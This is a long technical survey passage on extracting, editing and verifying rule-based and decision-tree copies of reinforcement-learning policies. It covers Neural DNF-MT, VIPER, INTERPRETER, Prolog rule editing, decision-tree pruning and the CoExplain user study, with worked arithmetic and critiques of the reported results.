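The win rate fell by only 1.4 percentage points, but chance decides most hands, so even large changes in the policy have little effect on that figure. The difference from the reference, in the last column, is more informative. It rose by 7.2 points, so extraction must have changed the preferred action in at least that share of states on average. The true share could be much higher, because any changes towards the reference would have offset changes away from it. Baugh and colleagues attribute the change to thresholding, but they don't report each program's fidelity to its own network.

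The extracted program is also hard to read. One example has 37 "and" rules, some of which make sense individually, such as one that holds when the agent has 20 without a usable ace and the dealer is not showing an ace, a nine or a ten. But the program also has 201 lines of probabilities, and each line specifies whether each of the 37 rules holds, for a total of more than 7,400 conditions. A table with one entry for each of the game's few hundred situations would be easier to use.

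In Taxi, the agent has to collect a passenger and deliver them to a hotel on a 25-square grid. It loses a point per step and 10 points for picking up or dropping off in the wrong place, and gains 20 for a delivery. Baugh and colleagues found no settings with which Neural DNF-MT learned this task by reinforcement learning. With unsuitable settings, agents learned to avoid the 10-point penalties by driving around until the 200-step limit. The researchers instead trained an ordinary network and distilled it into a Neural DNF-MT network. The distilled network averaged 7.9 points when it always took the most probable action, about the same as its teacher.

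Extraction harmed performance here too. In the processed networks, the agent never finished from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting states. A failed episode loses about 200 points, so these states would lower the average by more than two points. The reported average for random choice does not show this loss. It rose from 7.42 to 7.60 after extraction, although the paper's text describes a drop.

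Someone reading the Taxi rules would face another difficulty. The network's only input is a state number, calculated as

((row × 5 + column) × 5 + passenger) × 4 + destination

State 479, for example, means row 4, column 3, passenger code 4 and destination 3. One "and" rule in the printed program requires the state number to differ from more than 150 listed numbers. Each condition has an exact meaning, but nobody could say what the whole rule is for. The network might have learned shorter rules if the row, column, passenger and destination had been separate inputs.

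These policies are also too large to run as programs. A ProbLog solver took about two seconds per episode of Blackjack and had not finished one episode of Taxi after 30 minutes. The scores "after extraction" therefore come from thresholded networks, whose action probabilities match the programs' to three decimal places.

### Editing the Door Corridor policy

In Door Corridor, the agent sees a 3-by-3 grid of cells in front of it and can turn left, turn right, move forward or toggle a door open or closed. It has to turn right, pass through three closed doors and step onto a goal, which takes at least eight actions. An encoder, a small network placed before the "and" layer, converts each view into 16 true-or-false signals, a_0 to a_15. These are invented predicates, since training determines what each one responds to.

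Baugh and colleagues trained 32 agents, six of which never learned to finish the task. All but one of the other 26 yielded an ASP program that completed the corridor in the minimum number of steps and produced exactly one action at every step. In the remaining case, the thresholded rules sometimes produced two actions at once.

The researchers edited one of the successful programs for two variants of the task. In the first, the agent must stop in front of the goal and toggle it. In the second, it must stand on the goal and then toggle. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed both variants. The table shows the original program and the edits, with additions in bold.

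| Action | Original | Toggle the goal from in front | Toggle while standing on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn right | a_5 and a_8 | a_5 and a_8 | a_5 and a_8 **and a_11** |
| forward | a_2 | a_2 **and not a_1** | a_2 |
| toggle | a_3 | a_3, **or (a_1 and not a_3 and a_12)** | a_3, **or (not a_2 and not a_11)** |

Each edit adds a condition to one existing rule and adds one new rule. In the first variant, a_1 is apparently true when the agent faces the goal. The extra condition stops the agent from stepping forward then, and the new rule makes it toggle instead. In the second variant, the agent needs a rule for a situation where its original task would already have ended. The extra condition on turning right presumably prevents the agent from turning and toggling at the same time, because the view from the goal satisfies the old rule for turning.

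Putting the first edit back into the network takes three changes:

- **Forward.** The "and" unit gets a weight of 6 on a_2 and −6 on a_1, so β is 6 − 12 = −6. In an ordinary square with the way open, a_2 is 1 and a_1 is −1, and the total is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6. In front of the goal a_1 becomes 1, the total falls to −6 and the unit switches off.
- **New toggle rule.** Another "and" unit gets weights of 6, −6 and 6 on a_1, a_3 and a_12, and β is 6 − 18 = −12. When all three conditions hold, the total is 18 − 12 = 6.
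- **Toggle.** The "or" unit now has two inputs, each with a weight of 6, and β is 6. If only the new rule applies, the total is 6 − 6 + 6 = 6, which turns the action on.

Both edited networks completed their variants in the minimum number of steps without retraining. The edits therefore meet the earlier definition of editability for rules that use the network's own predicates. The new rule fully determines the action here, whereas RATLE's users could only add advice that might not outweigh the existing estimates.

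The demonstration is small, though, because the corridor never varies and each variant amounts to a single successful run of eight or nine actions. The ordinary network's failure shows that the task had changed, but the unedited Neural DNF-MT policy would have failed too. A more useful comparison would be between the time retraining takes and the time a person needs to find the right edit.

Baugh and colleagues also suggest, as future work, using an edited program as a warm start for further training. Weights of 6 could make that training slow. When tanh replaces the step function again, the slope of tanh at a total of 6 or −6 is about 0.00002, compared with 1 at zero, so hardly any error signal would pass back through the "and" units. KBANN had a milder form of the same problem.

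### What "forward if a_2" tells a reader

The proof of the two-way translation assumes that the inputs are already true or false, and Baugh and colleagues state that the translation does not support invented predicates. In Door Corridor, the proof guarantees that the thresholded network moves forward exactly when a_2 is true. It does not cover the encoder, which still determines when a_2 is true, even when a solver runs the program.

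To give the predicates a meaning, the researchers have a solver look for the smallest set of observations that accounts for each one. They call the result "a possible set" of definitions:

| Predicate | Possible definition |
|---|---|
| a_2 | the top right corner of the view is a wall |
| a_3 | there is a closed door one step ahead |
| a_5 | the agent is not in an open doorway, and there is no closed door one step ahead |
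| a_8 | the agent cannot see the cell two steps ahead |

With these definitions, "toggle if a_3" is just what a person would write, but "forward if a_2" is not. It means "move forward if the top right corner is a wall", and a wall there is not in itself a reason to move. The rule probably works because a closed door hides whatever lies behind it, so the corridor's side wall appears in that corner only when the way is open.

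Suppose the agent is in a wider corridor, with an open door ahead and bare floor in the top right corner. According to the definition, a_2 is false and the agent should not move forward. But the encoder calculates a_2 from a weighted sum of 36 numbers, and for a view unlike those in training, a_2 could come out true or false. A successful run through the original corridor contains only eight views, and many other definitions would fit them equally well. A reader therefore knows which predicate controls the action and has a plausible account of what it meant along one route, but cannot predict what the agent will do elsewhere.

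The edits depend on the same uncertain predicates. The programs for the two variants use a_1, a_11 and a_12, which the paper never defines. Whoever made the edits had to find signals that differ between the goal and the other squares, and could not simply write "toggle if the goal is ahead". The edit works as long as the encoder gives the expected signals, but an editor can't confirm that from the program or the proof. In a world this small, an editor could run the encoder on every possible view and list where each predicate is true, but camera images have far too many possible views for this.

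Later the same year, Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, pointed out that the search for definitions may find no solution at all. For numerical inputs, they replaced the encoder with predicates that have a fixed form:

p = tanh((x − t)/T)

Training adjusts the threshold t, and T shrinks during training so that p moves towards −1 or 1. If x is the greenhouse temperature and t settles at 28, the predicate means "hotter than 28 °C" for every possible temperature, so there is no need to search for a definition.

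Predicates with a clear meaning, unlike an encoder's unnamed ones, also let a reader notice when a rule makes no sense just by reading it. One of the paper's example programs diagnoses breast cancer from blood tests and other measurements. Its first rule requires feature 0 to be above −269.8 and at most 186.8, and feature 1 to be at most 58.7. In the usual version of this data set, the first two features are age in years and body mass index. If the numbering follows that order, the rule applies to practically everyone, and the program gives every patient the same diagnosis.

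### Why thresholding loses information

Thresholding treats all the conditions that survive the cut-off as equally important, but trained weights often differ in size for a reason. Baugh and colleagues give the example of an "and" unit with weights [−6, −2, −2, 2, −6]. The bias is 6 − 18 = −12. When every condition holds, the total is 18 − 12 = 6, and each condition that fails reduces it by twice the size of its weight:

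| What fails | Total | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | on |
| one small condition | 2 | on |
| two small conditions | −2 | off |
| one large condition | −6 | off |

The unit therefore turns on only when both large conditions and at least two of the three small ones hold. No single "and" can express this, because an "and" must either require a condition or leave it out. A cut-off below 2 keeps all five conditions, so the rule covers only one of the four input combinations that turn the original unit on. A cut-off between 2 and 6 keeps only the two large conditions, so the rule covers eight combinations, including four that don't turn the unit on.

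The failed Door Corridor program had a similar problem in its "or" layer. In the trained network, the unit for toggling had three inputs, with weights 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one situation, only the input with weight 0.76 was true. That input was too weak to turn the unit on, so the agent correctly chose to turn right. Thresholding raised all three weights to 6, so any one true input could turn the unit on, and in that situation the program recommended both turning right and toggling.

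A cut-off high enough to remove the misleading link would also have removed the single link that another unit depended on, because the same cut-off applies to the whole network and that link had a weight of only 0.56.

### Splitting a unit into several rules

Baugh and colleagues call such units "entangled", and replace each one with several smaller units before writing the rules. An "and" unit is on exactly when the weights of its failed conditions add up to less than half of the largest weight, ignoring signs. The method uses this fact as follows:

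1. List the conditions whose weights are below half of the largest. Only these can ever be missing from a rule.
2. Find every combination of them that adds up to less than half of the largest weight, and keep only those to which no further condition could be added.
3. For each combination, write a rule that leaves out those conditions and requires all the rest.

In the example, half of the largest weight is 3. One small condition has a weight of 2, which is below the limit, but two together have 4, which is not. Each rule therefore leaves out exactly one small condition:

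- not a_1, not a_5, not a_2 and not a_3
- not a_1, not a_5, not a_2 and a_4
- not a_1, not a_5, not a_3 and a_4

Together, these three rules match the original unit on all 32 input combinations. The researchers prove that the same method gives an exact translation of any "and" unit whose inputs are all exactly −1 or 1. Because the rules share the same conclusion, the "or" layer joins them without further changes.

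Like the subset searches of the early 1990s, the method can take exponential time, and it writes out every alternative. An M-of-N condition would describe this unit in a single line: "not a_1, not a_5 and 2 of {not a_2, not a_3, a_4}".

The researchers tested splitting on ten classification data sets. The table shows how much the F1 score fell when they converted trained networks into rules. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

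| Data set | Loss with thresholding | Loss with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Monk | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Breast cancer | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Mushrooms | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Diabetes | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Cars | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Forest cover | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Genes, *Arabidopsis* | 0.085 | 0.007 |
| Genes, budding yeast | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Genes, fission yeast | 0.141 | 0.013 |
| Genes, mammalian cells | 0.045 | 0.005 |

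Splitting reduced the loss on nine of the ten, and on most of these by about three quarters or more. The exception is forest cover, the only one in which an encoder invented the predicates. The proof does not apply there because the encoder's outputs need not be exactly −1 or 1.

The rule sets were much smaller than ordinary decision trees. On the diabetes data, they averaged about 28 rules, compared with more than 31,000 branches for the trees. The F1 scores were close, at 0.861 for the rule sets and 0.871 for the trees. But the trees were about 40 levels deep, which suggests that nothing limited their growth. A tree with a size limit would have been a fairer comparison.

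Splitting works only on the "and" layer. The inputs to an "or" unit are the outputs of "and" units, which may be far from −1 or 1. In one of the paper's examples, an "or" unit with weights of 3.43 and 1.28 receives inputs of −0.52 and 0.54 and is barely on. Rounding the inputs to −1 and 1 turns it off, although neither input has switched between true and false. Splitting the "or" units as well gave worse results than thresholding. The Door Corridor failure came from an "or" unit, so the new method would not necessarily have prevented it.

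Baugh and colleagues did not test splitting on policies. Blackjack would be a natural place to start, because a stochastic policy keeps its trained "or" layer and thresholding affects only the "and" units. More faithful rules might recover the lost wins, but splitting would add rules to a program that is already too long to read. In Taxi, the search could take far too long because some units depend on more than 150 inputs.

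## INTERPRETER and later systems: correcting rules copied from a trained network

Neural DNF-MT gives the network itself a rule-like structure. Another approach is to train an ordinary network, copy its behaviour into a separate decision tree or program, then correct and deploy the copy. Saulières's survey covers 34 works on such copies, of which 17 use decision trees and five use programs.

Once deployed, the copy no longer has to describe the network faithfully, but it can still perform worse than the network or inherit its mistakes.

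### Training the copy on its own states

The simplest way to copy a network is to record its actions while it plays and fit a decision tree to the recording. This often fails because the tree's small mistakes lead to states that the network never visits. For example, a network that always lands a craft smoothly provides no examples of recovering from a steep tilt, so the tree has not been trained to recover if it lets the craft tilt.

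Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, measured this effect on lunar lander, using ordered lists of rules instead of trees. The network scored 221. Lists fitted only to the network's flights scored between −467 and −240. Finer thresholds made these lists agree with the network more often on states from the network's flights, but the lists still crashed. The best score for a list also fitted to the list's own flights was 155.

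Ross, Gordon and Bagnell had provided the remedy in DAGGER (dataset aggregation), which collects training examples from the copy's own attempts. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted it to decision trees. Their method, VIPER, repeats five steps:

1. Play several games with the latest tree and collect the states it visits. (In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network plays.)
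2. Record the action that the network would choose in each of these states.
3. Add these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training sample in which a state appears more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
5. Fit a new tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.

At the end, VIPER returns the best of the trees. The weight in step 4 is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

which is the return that the network expects minus the return after the worst possible action. If opening the vent is worth 10 and shutting it 9.8, the state has a weight of 0.2. If shutting it is worth only 2, the weight is 8 and the state appears 40 times as often.

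Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with a corridor example in which agreement with the network poorly predicts return. Suppose the corridor has nine squares on each side of the start, with a prize of 30 points below the eighth square to the left and a prize of slightly less than 30 at the far right. The network walks left and turns down at the eighth square. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network on nine of its ten moves but misses the turn and earns nothing, while one that always goes right agrees on one move in ten and earns almost 30.

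On a version of Pong with a few named inputs, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21, while DAGGER without the weighting needed 7,967. A tree of 769 nodes is far too large for a person to take in, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

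### INTERPRETER's tree programs

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduces INTERPRETER, a method for making copies of a trained network that people can read and edit. INTERPRETER uses the same loop but limits the number of leaves, typically to a few dozen. It fits ten trees, gathering 10,000 game steps for each, and turns the best one into a short Python program of nested if-statements, merging branches that lead to the same action.

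The inputs are the positions of objects, which a separate tool reads from the game's memory. INTERPRETER drops any input that never changes, which reduces the inputs for the game Seaquest from 172 to 54. It then adds the difference between every pair of inputs, so that a single test can check whether the paddle is above the ball. A tree that can only compare one position with a fixed number needs many tests to approximate that check. Without the differences, no tree came close to the networks' scores on the Atari games, even with many nodes.

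The 64-node programs matched or beat their networks in six of eight Atari games. The programs also matched the networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but could not control two others, Walker2d and Hopper. Kohler and colleagues describe the scores on the remaining two Atari games as comparable, but also report that no program matched the network on one of them, Tennis. The researchers improved the Tennis results by extracting one 32-node program for each side of the court and switching between them.

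In these experiments, trees with the same number of nodes scored about the same whether or not they were trained with VIPER's weighting, contrary to what Bastani and colleagues had found on their own version of Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that the difference tests, the limit on leaves or poorly estimated Q-values could explain this.

The method also depends on having a good network to copy. When a network's training had failed, its copies did badly too. In the full game of StarCraft II, only the ProLoNet agents won any matches, so there would have been no useful ordinary network to copy.

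### Two edits to Atari programs

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the vertical positions of the two are 99.9% correlated. An agent can play well by watching the opponent instead of the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that trained networks do this. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, an agent that had scored highly could no longer catch the ball. Maps of the pixels that influenced its decisions had not revealed this problem.

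INTERPRETER's Pong program scored 15.5 out of a possible 21. One of its six tests compares the opponent's vertical position with 0.25. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in that test with the ball's. The edited program did equally well in the ordinary game and kept its performance in a variant where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Many other agents play much worse in that variant.

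The edit leaves the 0.25 threshold and both resulting actions unchanged, although training had fitted them to the opponent's position. That worked here because the two positions are normally almost interchangeable. If they were less closely correlated, the editor would also have had to find a new threshold. Delfosse, who worked on both papers, already knew about the shortcut, which weakens the case as evidence that readers can discover faults. The case does show that the fault is easy to locate in a program this short.

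According to its manual, Seaquest players should rescue divers, but the agent earns points by shooting enemies and gets none for each diver it saves, so both the network and its copy fail to bring the divers they collect to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of a 32-node program to send the submarine up when a condition on a diver's position holds. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The new line takes precedence over every other rule, including those that deal with sharks, and the percentage does not measure any harm this does to the rest of the agent's play.

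The Pong agent had found a shortcut to a correct reward, but the Seaquest agent had learned exactly what its reward encouraged, so training it for longer would not have helped.

The Seaquest program also shows the limits of readability. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences between inputs are easy to understand because they represent distances along one axis, but several tests in this program mix the axes. One subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's current vertical position and compares the result with 1.24. Adding a line above such tests is much easier than working out how to change one.

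### Prolog rules whose edits must raise the return

Kohler and colleagues chose their edits by hand. Garrido-Merchán automates the search and keeps an edit only if it raises the return. The copy is a program in Prolog, a logic language whose rules can contain variables, so the rule "move in direction D if D leads towards the key" covers every position of the key. The first rule that applies determines the action.

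In the main task, KeyDoor, the agent must pick up a key in one of two rooms, unlock the door and reach a goal in the other. It earns 1 point at the goal and loses 0.01 per step. The task has only 16,944 reachable states, so the method can record the network's most probable action in each. It then builds rules one at a time, choosing conditions that cover many of the remaining states and mostly predict the network's action correctly.

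The editing stage tries adding a more specific rule, changing the order or deleting a rule. It computes each edited program's return exactly by solving

v = r + γPv

Here v lists the expected return from each state, r the immediate rewards and P the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the program. The result does not depend on chance in test runs, so every accepted edit improves the program. The search stops when no single edit raises the return by a set margin, so it may not find the best possible program.

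Garrido-Merchán copied rules from 15 fully trained networks and from 15 whose training had stopped early. The rules from the fully trained networks already had the best possible return, 0.812, and the search accepted no edits to them. The other 15 sets of rules typically had a return of about 0.60 before editing. After at most two edits each, 14 of them reached 0.812 and the other reached 0.811. All 15 then had higher returns than the networks they came from, by 0.10 on average.

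In one of the edited programs, the rules amount to the following:

1. If there is an open path to the goal, follow it.
2. If standing on the key while the door is shut and the goal is in the other room, pick it up.
3. If there is a path to the key, follow it.
4. If next to the door with the key, open it.
5. If carrying the key, walk towards the door.
6. If not next to the door, try to pick something up.
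7. Otherwise, move up.
8. Otherwise, move right.

The first five rules make a sensible plan. Rule 6 serves no obvious purpose, and rule 8 can never apply because rule 7 covers every remaining case. The editing stage cannot remove such rules. Deleting a rule that never affects the outcome does not raise the return, so the search rejects the deletion.

The search can use edits from any source. Garrido-Merchán gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, three of the weaker programs to diagnose. Claude found that a rule for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent without the key got stuck there. It wrote four edits, the return test accepted all of them, and all three programs reached 0.812. The automatic search had evaluated between 57 and 98 candidates per program to reach the same score.

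A second task, DoorKey, tested whether rules learned on an 8 by 8 grid would work on other sizes. The Prolog programs, with about nine rules each, scored 0.947 on a 6 by 6 grid and 0.988 on a 16 by 16 grid. Decision trees that used absolute coordinates scored zero on both, since "column 5 or higher" means something different when the grid size changes. Trees that used the same relational conditions as the Prolog rules transferred about as well as the rules did, so the choice of conditions mattered more than whether they were written in Prolog or as a tree. Garrido-Merchán wrote those conditions by hand, including a procedure that finds the shortest path to an object, so much of the skill lies in code that was not extracted from the network.

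Relational rules have no advantage when the inputs are just a few physical measurements. On cart pole, the rule lists scored about 78 points lower than ordinary decision trees, averaged over several levels of detail.

### Pruning with a record of every step

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) edit decision trees to make them smaller. They start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, which they copy from trained networks with INTERPRETER's method. Their main algorithm, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited nodes and runs the smaller tree to measure its reward. If the reward is too low, DACP tries removing each half of the batch separately. It saves every accepted tree with its score, so a reviewer can see how each cut affected the score and return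 to an earlier version.

The lowest acceptable reward after each step is

min(max(previous reward − Δ, Φ), Γ)

Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, Φ is an absolute minimum, and Γ is the original reward minus Δ. Suppose the original tree scores 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160. The first cut must leave at least 190. If it leaves exactly 190, the next must leave at least 180, and so on down to 160. If a cut raises the reward to 230, the next must leave at least 190 instead of 220, because Γ caps the requirement. The algorithm in the paper's appendix, however, takes the lower of Φ and the previous reward minus Δ, so a tree that had fallen to 165 could be cut again to a reward of 155, below the minimum of 160.

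Ringer and Tokic tested pruning on ten tasks. On cart pole, one of the last steps reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without loss. The steps on a continuous version of lunar lander, where the network scored 262, are less orderly:

| Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 121 | 136.8 ± 157.8 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

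The 32-leaf tree is the obvious one to keep, because it is far smaller than the original and loses only about 30 points. But results vary so much between landings that the differences between neighbouring steps may be partly chance. A test that uses such averages to accept or reject each cut will sometimes make the wrong decision. The exact calculation used for KeyDoor avoids this problem.

Pruning rarely visited nodes first can remove rules for emergencies, as in Hirota and colleagues' method. Re-running the policy protects such a rule only if the emergency occurs during the test runs.

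Neither of these return tests could have identified the Atari edits as improvements. The Pong edit left the reward unchanged, so it would have failed Garrido-Merchán's criterion and passed DACP's, but only as an edit that does no harm. The Seaquest edit was meant to make the agent do something that the reward does not measure.

### Four checks that can disagree

There are four ways to check copied rules. One can measure how often they agree with the network, run them and measure the return, prove that they have a stated property, or compare them with what experts know. A policy can pass some of these checks and fail others:

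| Policy | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nine rules for cart pole (Garrido-Merchán) | Agreement: about 90% of states. Expert reading: pushes towards the side where the pole is tipping | Return: about 210, against the network's 490 |
| KeyDoor programs after editing (Garrido-Merchán) | Return: the best possible in 14 of 15 cases | Agreement: about 71% |
| 31-node tree for a simplified Pong (Bastani and colleagues) | Return: full marks in test games | Proof: loses from some starting positions |
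| Pong program (Kohler and colleagues) | Return: matches the network | Expert reading: watches the opponent instead of the ball |

**Agreement and return** come apart because some disagreements cost much more than others. The exact relation, which Garrido-Merchán takes from Kakade and Langford, is

network's return − copy's return = [1 / (1 − γ)] · Σ d(s) · A(s)

The sum is over the states where the network and its copy disagree. d(s) is the share of time the network spends in state s, with later steps weighted less. A(s) is the gain from taking the network's action once in s and following the copy afterwards. If A(s) is negative, the copy's choice was better.

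By itself, 95% agreement with the network is almost useless for predicting how well a copy will perform. If only the share of disagreements ε is known, the returns are guaranteed to differ by at most 2Rε / (1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward in one step. For the fully trained KeyDoor networks, ε was about 0.05, R is 0.99 and γ is 0.99, so the limit is about 990, although no policy in this task can earn more than 1. The actual difference was 0.073, in the copy's favour.

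**Proof** covers situations that test runs missed. In the simplified Pong, a single paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play. Both the network and VIPER's 31-node tree played perfectly in tests. Because the ball moves in straight lines and the tree consists of simple comparisons, Bastani and colleagues could write the game as linear inequalities. They then used the solver Z3 to search for a starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the ball does not return there within 40 steps. If none exists, the paddle never loses, because each return is itself a starting position from which the ball will return again.

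Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. The researchers traced this to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the edited tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also fixed the problem.

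A proof like this requires an exact model of the game. The researchers did not have one for Atari Pong, so they could check only how much the inputs could change without changing the action. The check took under three seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a neural network, the same kind of check took between 12 and 649 seconds at four states and had not finished after an hour at the fifth.

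A proof also covers only the property that someone specified. On cart pole, a tree with a single test earned the full reward, and Z3 proved, using a simplified model of the physics, that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. Bastani and colleagues examined a cart-pole network and its tree for stability, meaning that the pole settles towards upright. Both earned the full reward, which only required the pole not to fall, but neither was stable. To get a provably stable tree, they had to copy a controller from control theory instead of one trained by reinforcement learning.

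**Comparison with expert knowledge** can reveal that rules give the right actions for the wrong reasons. The Pong program is one example. Kohler and colleagues give another from farming, where they copied an expert's maize fertiliser schedule instead of a network. The expert applies 27 units of fertiliser 39 days after planting, 35 units at 45 days and 54 units at 80 days. The copy took the same action as the expert in every state and earned the same average reward, so it passed the first two checks.

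The copy contains no test for day 45 or day 80. Instead, it makes the two later applications depend on whether

nitrogen − days since planting < −17.5

If "nitrogen" is the total applied so far, this one test fits the expert's schedule because the quantities and dates happen to give the same difference twice. After the first dose the total is 27, and 27 − 45 = −18, so the test passes on day 45. After the second dose the total is 62, and 62 − 80 = −18, so it passes again on day 80.

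Suppose a farmer edits the first dose in the program from 27 to 37 units. The test then passes only when the number of days exceeds 54.5, so the second dose arrives on day 55 instead of day 45. The expert's schedule does not link the date of the second dose to the size of the first. An agronomist who worked through the test would object to it, but measuring agreement or reward under the original schedule could not reveal the problem. Kohler and colleagues consulted an agricultural expert, who confirmed that the program relies on sensible inputs, but this is a weaker check than approving the tests themselves.

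A deployed copy can be edited, and the program then runs exactly as written. But changing one line can have effects that the editor did not intend, because other lines depend on the same quantities.

### The original network keeps its mistakes

Editing the copied program does not change the original network. After the Pong correction, the program bases its moves on the ball, while the network still bases its moves on the opponent. This difference is irrelevant if the program is the only policy in use, but it matters in at least three situations.

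If the tree copied from a network performs too poorly to replace it, an operator might keep running the network and use the tree to explain it. On the walking robot Walker2d, Ringer and Tokic's network averaged 3,917 points and their tree only 1,815, even before pruning. Correcting a tree used this way would not change the robot's behavior, and would make the tree a less accurate description of the policy that controls the robot.

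If someone trains the network further and copies it again, the new copy will probably contain the old mistake, possibly in a different place. A self-contained line, such as the one for Seaquest's divers, can go at the top of the new program. But the Pong correction changed a variable inside one test, so a person would have to find the corresponding test in the new program, if there is one.

Continuing the imitation loop can undo a correction, because in each round VIPER and INTERPRETER label the states the copy visits with the network's actions. If the edited Pong program played in the variant with the motionless opponent, the loop would label the states the program visited with the network's mistaken moves, and the next tree would learn them.

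A proof about a copy of a network does not carry over to the network, because the two can behave differently. Bastani and colleagues' decision tree lost from one starting position, but the network it was copied from did not, so copying introduced that fault. The repaired tree provably never loses, but the researchers had no way to rule out that the network loses from other positions.

When the network itself has to change, Baugh and colleagues' edits can be written back into a Neural DNF-MT network because its units correspond to rules. Delfosse and colleagues instead removed the opponent from their Pong agent's inputs and retrained it. This requires a full training run, but neither the new network nor any copy of it can rely on the opponent's position.

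## CoExplain and other user studies: whether people can read and edit the rules

In most of the cases so far, the people who edited the rules had also built the system. In *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), university students edited them instead. The system, CoExplain, displays a neural network as a decision tree that the user can rewrite. Its tasks are to predict whether a person's income, a house's sale price or a patient's risk of heart disease is high. Like KBANN's DNA tasks, these are easier to check and correct than a policy, because one prediction doesn't affect the next case.

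### Reading, writing and enhancing

CoExplain gives users rules to read by fitting a decision tree to the network's predictions. In the main study, the trees had at most four levels and 16 leaves, and their fidelity averaged about 97% on each task.

For writing, CoExplain parses the user's tree into a network:

1. Each test becomes two units, one for "yes" and one for "no". For the test x ≥ τ, they output σ(x − τ) and σ(τ − x).
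2. Each path through the tree becomes a unit that joins its test results with a continuous "and", max(0, p + q − 1). For three tests this becomes max(0, p + q + r − 2).
3. Each possible answer becomes an output unit, which adds up the paths that lead to it and caps the total at 1.

This conversion, which Chen and colleagues call exact, would be exact if the tests returned only 0 or 1. But training requires the smooth function σ, so the network can contradict the tree near a threshold. For example, at 27.5 °C and 79.5% humidity, the gardener's tree keeps the vent shut because the hour is warm but neither hot nor damp. In the network, "hot" and "damp" each return 0.38, their opposites return 0.62, and "warm" returns almost exactly 1. The one-test path for hot hours gives "open" a score of 0.38, while the three-test path to "shut" scores only 0.62 + 1 + 0.62 − 2 = 0.24, so the network opens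 the vent. Long paths lose more than short ones because each uncertain test lowers the path's score.

Yes-or-no inputs are always near the threshold. If marital status is 0 or 1 and the test compares it with 0.5, the published formula returns only 0.62 for a married person. A steeper σ would make the network follow the written tree more closely.

CoExplain also adds spare units and layers so that training can extend the tree. The spare units start with weights of zero. But a ReLU unit receives no gradient when its incoming and outgoing weights are all exactly zero, so these units would need small random starting weights, like KBANN's, for training to use them.

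The third function, enhancing, trains the parsed network on data and distils a new tree from it. The user chooses between two versions. Threshold enhancement adjusts only the biases of the first layer, which hold the thresholds, and the user can lock any threshold. Topology enhancement lets training change every weight, so tests can appear, disappear or change places.

### Staying close to what the user wrote

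Topology enhancement could easily discard the user's tree, so CoExplain trains with three terms:

loss = data error + λ_b · behaviour error + λ_t · structure error

The data error compares the predictions with the correct answers, and the behaviour error compares them with the answers of the user's tree. The structure error depends on the tree edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and updates needed to turn one tree into the other. Removing the question "warm?" from the gardener's tree takes two deletions, one for the test and one for its "shut" leaf. Changing 28 °C to 29 °C takes one update, and so does changing it to 60 °C, which would stop the test from ever passing. The behaviour error discourages the change to 60 °C because it would alter many predictions. KBANN's penalty, by contrast, applied to individual weights, which CoExplain's users never see.

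The edit distance has no gradient because it changes in whole steps and a separate algorithm produces the tree. Chen and colleagues therefore train a model to estimate the distance from the network's weights. Their published structure error is the squared difference between the estimated and actual distances. Taken literally, this term encourages accurate estimates rather than small distances, since the error is zero when a distance of 12 is estimated as 12. To keep the tree close to the user's, training has to penalise the estimated distance itself, and the program presumably does this.

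The user sets λ_b and λ_t with two sliders, one for similarity of predictions and one for similarity of structure. The interface then shows the enhanced tree beside the user's own, lists every change and gives the accuracy of each tree. The user can accept all of the new tree, part of it or none.

### Fourteen people with a plain editor

Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues watched 14 students write rules for the three tasks in a simple editor. Each student received a "guideline" rule for the task and could see how accurate their own rule was as they worked.

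The guideline rules were more accurate, but most of the students preferred rules that matched their own reasoning. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." Another adopted a guideline, but only because she agreed with its reasoning about living area and building quality.

The students had the most trouble with thresholds. They often knew which attributes mattered and in which direction, but not where to put the cut-off. One wanted to be told the normal resting blood pressure. Others guessed a number and then tried nearby ones to see whether accuracy rose. After several rounds with little progress, some gave up on their rules and started again with different ones.

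This division of knowledge suits threshold enhancement, since people supply the conditions and the numbers come from data. ProLoNets start with a similar division, but training can change the conditions.

### The main study

The main study had 43 participants, aged 19 to 30, from 18 university subjects. Fifteen could only read the network's tree (Read-only), 14 could edit the tree by hand (Editable) and 14 could also use the enhancements (CoExplain). Everyone did all three tasks, with 20 cases in each.

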